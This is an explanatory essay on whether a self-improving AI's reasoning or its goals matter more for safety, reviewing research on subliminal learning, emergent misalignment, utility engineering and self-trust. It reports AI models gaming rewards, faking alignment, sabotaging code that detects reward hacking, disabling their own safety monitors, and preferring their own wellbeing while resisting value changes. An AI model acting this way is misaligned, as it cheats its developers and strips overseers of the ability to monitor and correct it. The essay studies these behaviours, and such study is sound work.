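Starting the teacher and student from the same model helps pass on a preference, at least when students learn from numbers. When the models matched, 97% of students came to like the chosen animal more than any student in the comparison group did. The typical increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% of students did so, with a typical increase of less than one point. But when students learned from the teacher's next-word probabilities,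 as developers often have models do, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matching models.

Tang and colleagues also looked for what transferred the preference. They counted how often a teacher chose each number, then randomly generated new sequences with the same frequencies. A filter for references to animals would not flag any of these sequences. They still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family.

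Most of this work concerns small models and favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tests whether a skill, which is harder to transfer, can also pass from teacher to student. The teacher learned to predict the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text and word probabilities scored 0.38, compared with 0.27 for a simple linear formula. The gain is modest, but it means that this kind of training can pass on abilities as well as preferences.

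### When one bad habit spreads

Cloud and colleagues made their misaligned teacher with a method from an earlier experiment that addresses the second question, whether a model can start behaving badly without reasoning any worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and recommended wiping out humanity. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

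Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for a security lesson. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. The effect seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured ability and behaviour together. They trained eight open models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause bad behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of the training data. They then tested the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, leaving out questions on the same subject as the training data. They also tested each model's science knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions.

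The shift in the table is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, if a model misbehaved in 10% of its answers before training and 37% afterwards, the rate rose by 27 points out of a possible 90, a shift of 0.30. The other columns are in percentage points, and every figure is an average over the thirteen datasets.

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in test scores | Change in coherent answers |
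|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B behaved noticeably worse after training, yet their test scores rose slightly. The scores alone would have made the training look harmless. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, bad behaviour hardly increased, so the prompts weren't the cause.

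The experiments don't completely separate reasoning from goals, though. Most of the models also gave many more confused answers, which Domingues and colleagues excluded when they measured behaviour. But a model that rambles a quarter more often has become worse in a way that the three tests didn't detect. One of the eight bad behaviours, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), also looks more like a failure of reasoning or knowledge than a bad goal.

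The most recent models in the group barely changed, which may be encouraging. But Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8-27B changed little because its unusual design meant the add-on they trained left much of the network untouched. They also trained each model only once on each dataset and relied on AI judges.

The study also found a problem with the usual way of measuring the effect, which is to ask a model eight questions from Betley and colleagues' paper and report one number. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on those questions, but the longer test showed a clear shift towards discrimination. Pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions often differed widely in deception.

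### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In those experiments, somebody chose bad examples and trained a model to copy them. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked whether the same thing could happen by accident during ordinary training, through reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the measured reward while bypassing what the designers intended. For example, a program might quit early in a way that the testing software wrongly records as a success.

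In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a model about some reward-hacking tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it started to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to be aligned and cooperated with users who had malicious plans. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking.

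Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but it mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. Two models could thus learn the same tricks but differ in how much they misbehaved elsewhere, apparently because one had learned to cheat against its designers' wishes and the other with their permission.

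Filtering out the cheating was less effective. Askin and colleagues cite the same work as finding that a model can become misaligned from reward-hacking data even after researchers remove the episodes that contain cheating. They treat this as another case of subliminal learning.

It's hard to tell how training changed the model's reasoning. Its scores on the training tasks rose partly because it was cheating, so they don't show whether it had become a better programmer. MacDiarmid and colleagues also taught the model the tricks and picked tasks where the tricks would work, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can go wrong in this way, but not how often it does.

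### Do models' preferences become more consistent?

A bad answer doesn't reveal what a model is trying to achieve, if anything. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made 23 language models choose between two at a time. They repeated each choice and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that a model would prefer one outcome to the other.

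They then fitted a utility function to these probabilities. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the result is Φ(1), or about 84%. The better this formula predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, the more consistent the model's preferences are.

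Larger models were more consistent. The chance of finding a circle of preferences, like the one with tea, coffee and juice, fell below 1% in the largest models. Larger models' preferences between gambles also matched the expected utilities of the outcomes more closely. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

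More capable models had more consistent preferences, but not always better ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. But more capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by force.

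Critics have questioned whether these are really the models' preferences. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They compared all seven versions with the same 30 alternatives. A model that likes an outcome because of some feature should choose it at least as often when it has more of that feature.

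OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept all seven versions in order in only 41.3% of the comparisons, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did so in 54.1%. When the models reasoned before answering, the figures rose to 58.6% and 74.3%. The test is strict, since one small dip among the seven counts as a failure. But the results suggest that reasoning before answering reliably makes a model's preferences more consistent, and that being larger does not.

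The choices may also depend on the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment with five models but told them they were choosing as part of a task, such as writing a news article or a school essay. The broad ranking stayed much the same; for example, all the models preferred saving a life to receiving money. But on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and for a typical pair of outcomes the largest rate of exchange was about two and a half times the smallest.

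When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death for six out of seven world regions. When writing a video script, it did so for two. In the other settings, including the one with no task, it never did. It's hard to say which of these, if any, is Claude's real preference.

The preferences also seem to have little effect on how hard a model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found consistent preferences in seven models, much as Mazeika and colleagues had. They then asked each model to write something, such as an essay or a grant proposal, for a competition in which a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if the model won. If these preferences motivated the models, they should have written better when the prize was an outcome they had ranked highly. Judges who didn't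 know the prize preferred the pieces written for those outcomes 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the models were instead told how important it was to do well, judges preferred the resulting pieces 76.8% of the time.

The models' work did get worse when the prize would fund something obviously harmful. Judges preferred it to the version with no named cause only 40.5% of the time. Safety training may explain this. Zhou and Ackerman tested only writing quality, so a preference that doesn't affect the quality of an essay might still affect which action an agent chooses.

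A questionnaire therefore isn't enough to show how a grid controller would behave. The controller could rank hospitals above data centres in every forced choice and still act differently when balancing supply on a cold night. Ranking data centres above hospitals wouldn't prove that it would cut off the hospitals, either.

### Drift over repeated improvement

All these studies examine a model once or twice, but the engineers are worried about a long chain of successors. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drift by having Qwen3-8B improve its work on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering, for up to 20 rounds per task. After each round, they calculated a "Goal Drift Index" from changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical pattern of its answers. They set an alarm level of 0.44 after a trial on a few tasks.

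Programming quality rose by 18.3% and mathematics quality by 16.8%, but truthfulness improved by only 3.8%. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas, below the alarm level. The model never broke a rule in programming or mathematics but did so 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half of those cases involved making things up.

This fits the pattern in which a system improves most where success is easy to check. But despite its name, the index measures how much the answers changed, not whether a goal changed. A controller whose goal had always been to black out the city could score zero for drift, while one that found a much better way to protect hospitals could be flagged. The rounds also revised work on individual tasks, which is very different from one system designing the next. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled before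 the limit, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

Little better evidence is available. Pu and colleagues reviewed research on systems that improve their own methods of improvement and found that it concentrates on gains in ability. Few studies check ability, obedience to constraints and human control in the same series of systems. Pu and colleagues also cite a case in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness on an outside test fell.

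### What evidence about goals do developers have?

Developers can inspect training data before they use it, test a model's behaviour, and monitor the model in use. Inspection can miss harmful data, as subliminal learning showed. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

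Subliminal learning may also help investigators. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes models that have learned to conceal their quirks. A student trained on such a model's outputs often picks up the quirk and admits to it when questioned. Some students described the quirk in detail even though the teacher had never explained it in the training text. The proposed explanation is that the student learns the quirk faster than it learns to hide it. Engineers who suspect that a successor is lying about its goals could therefore train a student on its ordinary work and question the student instead. However, success with quirks that researchers planted doesn't establish that the method would find a goal that nobody expected.

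In its October 2026 review of Anthropic, METR thought the company was probably right to judge that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe because of misalignment. METR's main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It relied much less on the safeguards around them or on their alignment training.

METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR wasn't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

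METR's main reason for calling the risk low is the model's limited ability, and that reason gets weaker with each successful upgrade. It might no longer apply if the next model had exactly the same goals but were much better at reasoning.

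## Which matters more, certifying the reasoning or certifying the goals?

If the next model had good goals, better reasoning would be welcome, because a system with good goals can still do a lot of harm by reasoning badly. Suppose the grid controller has exactly the goal its engineers wanted, but it believes a cable can carry 120 megawatts when the limit is 100. During a storm it sends 110 megawatts through the cable to a hospital. The cable overheats, a safety switch cuts it off, and the hospital loses power. An engineer who inspected the controller's goal afterwards would find nothing wrong with it.

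### The procrastination paradox

An agent with a good goal can also fail by trusting its future selves too much. Suppose a hospital's backup generator needs a repair, and the goal is achieved if the repair happens on any day, however late. A new version of the controller takes over each day, forever. Every version leaves the generator alone if it can prove that a later version will make the repair, and otherwise makes the repair itself. Each version also assumes that whatever the next version proves is true.

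Monday's version reasons like this:

1. Tuesday's version will either make the repair or leave it.
2. If Tuesday's version leaves it, that will be because it has proved that a later version will make the repair.
3. Whatever Tuesday's version proves is true.
4. So in either case, the repair will happen after Monday.

Under the rule, Monday's version therefore does nothing. Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so does every version after it, so the generator is never fixed.

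Every version has proved the false statement that a later version will make the repair, so their theories are unsound. But they never run into a contradiction, because on any given day they can only confirm from the records that the repair hasn't happened yet. The theory with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" avoided contradiction for much the same reason, even though the axiom is false. *Embedded Agency* pairs the paradox with the Löbian obstacle: agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while agents that trust their future selves without any reason tend to be consistent but unsound.

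The mistake is in the third step. Each version is confident only because the next one is, and no version has independent grounds for that confidence. If the series had a last version, it couldn't prove that a successor would follow, so it would make the repair. The countdown from T₅ to T₀ would therefore get the generator fixed, though it looked like a defect when the parent wanted an endless line of equally strong successors.

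Switching from proofs to probabilities doesn't necessarily help. Let pₙ be the probability that version n or a later one makes the repair, and suppose an idealised oracle tells every version these probabilities. The oracle's answers only have to be consistent with each other and with what the versions do. Version n must make the repair if pₙ₊₁ is less than 1; otherwise, the repair is optional.

Suppose some pₙ were less than 1. Then pₙ₊₁ would also be less than 1, since it can't be larger than pₙ. Version n would therefore have to make the repair, which would make pₙ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every pₙ is 1. But then no version has to make the repair, and the oracle can keep predicting a repair that never happens.

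The paradox depends heavily on the infinite future. If each day's delay reduced the value of the repair by 10%, Monday's version could get 1 by acting immediately and at most 0.9 by waiting, so it would act. It's reasonable to doubt that a real controller would ever get stuck like this. The paradox is more useful as a warning to anyone trying to avoid the Löbian obstacle, because a theory that lets each generation trust the next can be worse than useless if the trust has no basis.

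### Do capable models fail consistently?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) tries to measure whether real models that do something unintended are consistently pursuing the wrong goal or are just "a hot mess", taking actions that don't further any goal.

Their method was to give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

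Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a power station should produce 100 megawatts, and engineers repeatedly ask three controllers for the right setting:

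| Controller's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 half the time, 120 half the time | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 90 half the time, 110 half the time | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues applied similar measures to multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, to software repairs, and to questions about safety. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models. All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

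The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were noticeably less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked an open-ended question about being disconnected.

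The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to keep heading for it over many steps.

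Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as we would expect from statistics. This is much less useful for a grid controller, which can't repeat an action and average the results when a single mistake could black out a city.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They still think their results make it relatively more important to study reward hacking and badly specified goals. Their tasks had well-defined right answers, which left little room for the training objective itself to be wrong. They worry that if the objective is wrong, it will cause most of the error as models get better at achieving whatever they were trained to achieve.

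### What the critics of the study say

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance rather than the amount of error. A model with tiny errors, nearly all of them from variance, would score close to 1, which makes it extremely "incoherent" by this measure even though it would be extremely good at achieving its goals. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score close to 0.

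RobertM also points out that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks ability. This seems to me the most important objection for anyone who wants to separate reasoning from goals. The controller with the false belief about the cable would overload it in every similar storm, so its error counts as bias even though its goal is fine. The procrastinating controller is consistent too, since it leaves the generator broken every day. So a measure of consistency can't by itself distinguish wrong goals from bad reasoning.

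In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the study's authors agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The author still defended the main findings that longer tasks very reliably produce less consistent errors and that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent. RobertM, however, reads the results on model size as mostly showing no change or an improvement in consistency. The author also argued that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. That may be right, but a trend in answers to exam questions could easily not hold for a system with reasons to hide what it is doing.

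*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the main result. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, longer attempts would reach more varied answers because of the nature of the questions, even if the models had no particular tendency to lose track. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule out this explanation.

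Inconsistent errors may also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that a model might lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation and still choose badly. Only the last is a problem with the model's values.

Suppose the engineers tell the controller in the morning that a hospital on line 7 has no working generator, and that afternoon it cuts off line 7. They could rerun the afternoon with a reminder just before the decision. If the controller then leaves line 7 on, it had probably lost track of the warning. If it had never received the warning, they could instead give it an easy way to ask about the hospital and see whether it does. A failure that persisted through both changes would look more like a problem with its goals. The critique predicts that most failures would disappear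 after one of these changes, but it doesn't report any such tests.

OpenAI faced this kind of uncertainty in October 2026, when it reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

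### Would a good reasoner solve the problem for us?

AI safety researchers have disagreed for years about how much effort to put into the theory of self-trust. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano doubts that it deserves priority. He imagines an agent, A, that shares our values and estimates every quantity as well as we do. If A considers building a successor, B, the value of a world that contains B is just another quantity for A to estimate. A will tend to see that building B is good if B has the same goals, and should also see if B is too risky.

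A doesn't need an axiom that everything it believes is true, and people don't have one either. They trust their own judgment because it has worked reasonably well before, and they change their minds when they learn something that outweighs it. Christiano therefore expects researchers to deal with self-trust on the way to human-level AI, or to be able to safely hand the problem to such an AI.

He also thinks that people who fear long chains of rewrites overestimate how many there would be. Ten improvements of 30% each would make a system more than 13 times as efficient, at which point its own new designs would have replaced the original work. At Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 0.1% risk per rewrite, the system's goals would have a 99% chance of surviving ten rewrites, compared with 37% for 1,000.

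But a 30% improvement might be a package of 100 smaller changes. If each change had an independent 0.1% risk, ten packages would be as dangerous as 1,000 separate rewrites. Christiano answers that related changes tend to fail together, and that old versions can watch new ones at work. He adds that few bugs would leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it aims for. Experiments on subliminal learning and emergent misalignment have since made this harder to believe, because apparently harmless or narrow training data changed models' behaviour on unrelated questions.

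The best reply to Christiano is that an AI may be able to improve itself before it can do so safely. A system that excels at mathematics and programming might do most of the work of designing its successor while being poor at weighing risks or understanding its own goals. Bostrom has called this a "competence gap". Eurisko, an early self-improving program, created a rule that did nothing except raise the program's rating of that rule, and it did not detect that the rule was worthless.

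Christiano accepts that abilities may develop unevenly, but he doesn't think designing a successor with the right goals is an especially hard extra problem, particularly for people who have already built one AI that does what they want. It would also be odd for a system to understand why its designs work so well but have no idea why it is motivated to use them as it does.

This doesn't seem so odd with today's systems. A language model can explain how developers train language models but can't look up which goals its training produced. More importantly, Christiano's agent A *starts* with our values. His argument is a good reason to think that an aligned and capable system could look after its own reasoning, but it doesn't cover how to build such a system.

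### Is a theory of reasoning worth the effort?

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a broader criticism of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". This research covers the four topics on reliability in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda. Dewey described its aim as a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions.

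Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave this work only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if it matured and researchers did little else on alignment. He lowered that estimate to about 10% to account for the other alignment work researchers would probably do.

He couldn't find a case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict or fix a problem in a real one. The theoretical agent AIXI, probably the best-known example of such a description, had had little practical effect. Fewer AI researchers supported the work than he would have expected if it were very promising. He also thought it would be better to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that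 people had endorsed, which seemed unlikely.

Nate Soares said that MIRI didn't expect the code for an advanced AI to be bug-free or proved safe. He thought a system with a serious design flaw would most likely not work, though it might also be misaligned in an obvious way that its developers couldn't fix in time. He was more worried about small choices early in the design that make a system very hard to align later.

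His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. A program that misses the marker can read or write far past the end of the text, and attackers were still exploiting this decades later, though the designers had intended no harm.

Soares also thought that basic theory helps people recognise the right tools for a problem, as probability theory has done in machine learning. He wanted to understand how a system reasons so that designers could make sure its reasoning was "directed at solving the right problems". On this view, research on reasoning is partly research on goals, because designers have to understand a system's reasoning before they can direct it.

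Dewey's guess about the kind of AI that was coming has held up well. The strongest systems of 2026 learned from enormous amounts of human writing and feedback rather than being derived from axioms about rational agents. But his hope that learning from people would also give us confidence in a system has held up less well so far. When METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, it didn't rely mainly on alignment training. Dewey preferred other research to MIRI's but still wanted to fund some of MIRI's, because few other people would do it and he valued even a 10% chance that it would be very useful.

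### Can each change come with its own proof?

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, argued about whether the Löbian obstacle would matter in practice. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer copy of his brain that tried to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein thought that careful human reasoning wouldn't make each change safe enough, so the copy would either end up with very different values or realise the danger and stop. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to get the confidence the copy would need.

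Steinhardt replied that designers can restrict themselves to changes they know how to check. For example, they could divide all possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every group that could follow each one. The list would include every transition that does happen, though it might also include some that never do. Because the list is finite, a computer could check that no path led to a disaster. Designers could also require every proposed change to come with a proof that it was safe.

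Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work begins with that second rule. Suppose AI number 1 builds number 2, and so on up to number 1,000,000. No one can examine the millionth design today. We'd like to argue that it will be safe because the 999,999th builds only safe successors, which it does because the 999,998th built it that way. Every step relies on the principle that a change proven safe really is safe. People accept this principle when they reason about the first AI, but by Löb's theorem the AI can't prove it about its own theory.

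Another participant in the discussion described a cake-baking robot in a box with a puppy and a red button that would kill the puppy. A carefully checked safety module blocks any action with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The robot may also rewrite its own code if the module approves. The module should presumably let it replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, because both routines put a list in the same order, and one can prove this without any general claim about the robot's future proofs.

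Replacing the safety module is much harder, especially if the new module will approve actions by finding proofs in the same theory. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what kind of improvements matter. Steinhardt is right that the obstacle will rarely get in the way if they mostly resemble the sorting routine, but Fallenstein's concern is reasonable if a system has to hand over its judgment about what is safe to something smarter. Steinhardt complained that he had never seen a concrete example of the obstacle in a realistic system, and Fallenstein admitted that nobody could write down any realistic self-rewriting AI.

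Abram Demski still works on trust between agents but has lost interest in the Löbian approach. Demski thinks that results about probabilities can be strong enough, and that it's better to prove safety properties of a whole system than to demand a logical proof about every action. The work continues because Demski and colleagues argue that an intelligent agent must have safety properties at first and must not be motivated to remove them later. Demski also wants to study AI systems that serve people who are uncertain about their own values. This would bring the theory closer to the human problem of specifying goals, though Demski concedes that it is still far from yielding useful practical advice.

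### Worse, likelier or harder to rule out

These disputes about whether reasoning or goals matter more may be about different questions, because "matter more" can mean that a failure would do more damage, is more likely, or is harder to rule out in advance. A power company might have a hundred blown fuses for every sabotaged substation, but worry much more about sabotage because it does more damage, and still find sabotage easier to guard against.

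| Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | Which failure is likelier? | Inconsistent errors, on long and difficult tasks |
| RobertM | Which failure is worse? | A very capable system acting against our interests, even if its few errors are inconsistent |
| Christiano | Which is harder to rule out? | Not failures of self-trust, if the system already reasons well and shares our values |
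| Fallenstein | Which is harder to rule out? | Mistakes over a huge number of self-modifications |
| Steinhardt | Which is harder to rule out? | Not those mistakes, if designers choose changes they can check |

Hägele and colleagues could be right about how often models fail inconsistently, and RobertM could still be right about which failure to fear. Dewey and Soares were mainly debating which research would help, which depends on whether anyone has a promising method as well as on how bad the problem is. Research on a terrible problem may be a poor use of grant money if nobody knows how to approach it.

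Soares and Fallenstein's view that a system needs both reliability and beneficial goals is compatible with any answer in the table. Suppose a successor has a 90% chance of reasoning well enough and a 20% chance of having good enough goals, and these are independent. The chance of getting both is 18%. Making its reasoning perfect would raise this to 20%, while increasing the chance of good goals to 30% would raise it to 27%. Both are necessary, but work on the weaker one does more good. If the percentages were swapped, the weaker one would be the reasoning.

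### When better reasoning does more harm

That calculation treats every failure as equally bad, which is a serious simplification. Suppose a controller has the goal of blacking out a hospital. It has to get four steps right, such as cutting both supply lines, disabling the generator and silencing the alarm. A blackout does 1,000 units of harm. If the controller gets any step wrong, it causes a brief local power cut that does 20 units of harm, and the engineers shut the controller down.

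A sound controller, whose theory correctly describes the grid and which finds the proofs it needs, gets all four steps right and does 1,000 units of harm. An unsound controller has so many false beliefs about the grid that it gets each step right only half the time. It succeeds with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so its expected harm is

0.0625 × 1,000 + 0.9375 × 20 = 81.25

The unsound controller does less than a tenth as much harm, because its mistakes get in the way of its goal.

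Now suppose a controller has the good goal of carrying out a four-step repair, and a mistake again causes a brief power cut. The sound version does no harm. The unsound version makes at least one mistake 93.75% of the time, so its expected harm is 0.9375 × 20, or 18.75.

| | Good goal | Bad goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound reasoning | 18.75 | 81.25 |
| Sound reasoning | 0 | 1,000 |

When the engineers don't know which goal their controller has, replacing its unsound reasoning with sound reasoning reduces the expected harm only if the chance of a bad goal is below 2%. The change prevents 18.75 units of harm if the goal is good and adds 918.75 if it is bad, so the break-even chance is 18.75/937.5.

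The numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefits of a controller that does its job well. A more dangerous repair would raise the cutoff. An unsound controller could also do more harm than a sound one with the same bad goal, for example if it tried to black out one hospital and blacked out the whole city instead.

The table also assumes that the engineers notice the first failed attempt. If they mistook each failure for an ordinary fault and let the unsound controller try ten times, its chance of blacking out the hospital at least once would rise from about 6% to 48%. An unsound controller could also waste a lot of effort on confused or conflicting plans and still defeat the people trying to stop it, if it were sufficiently smarter than them.
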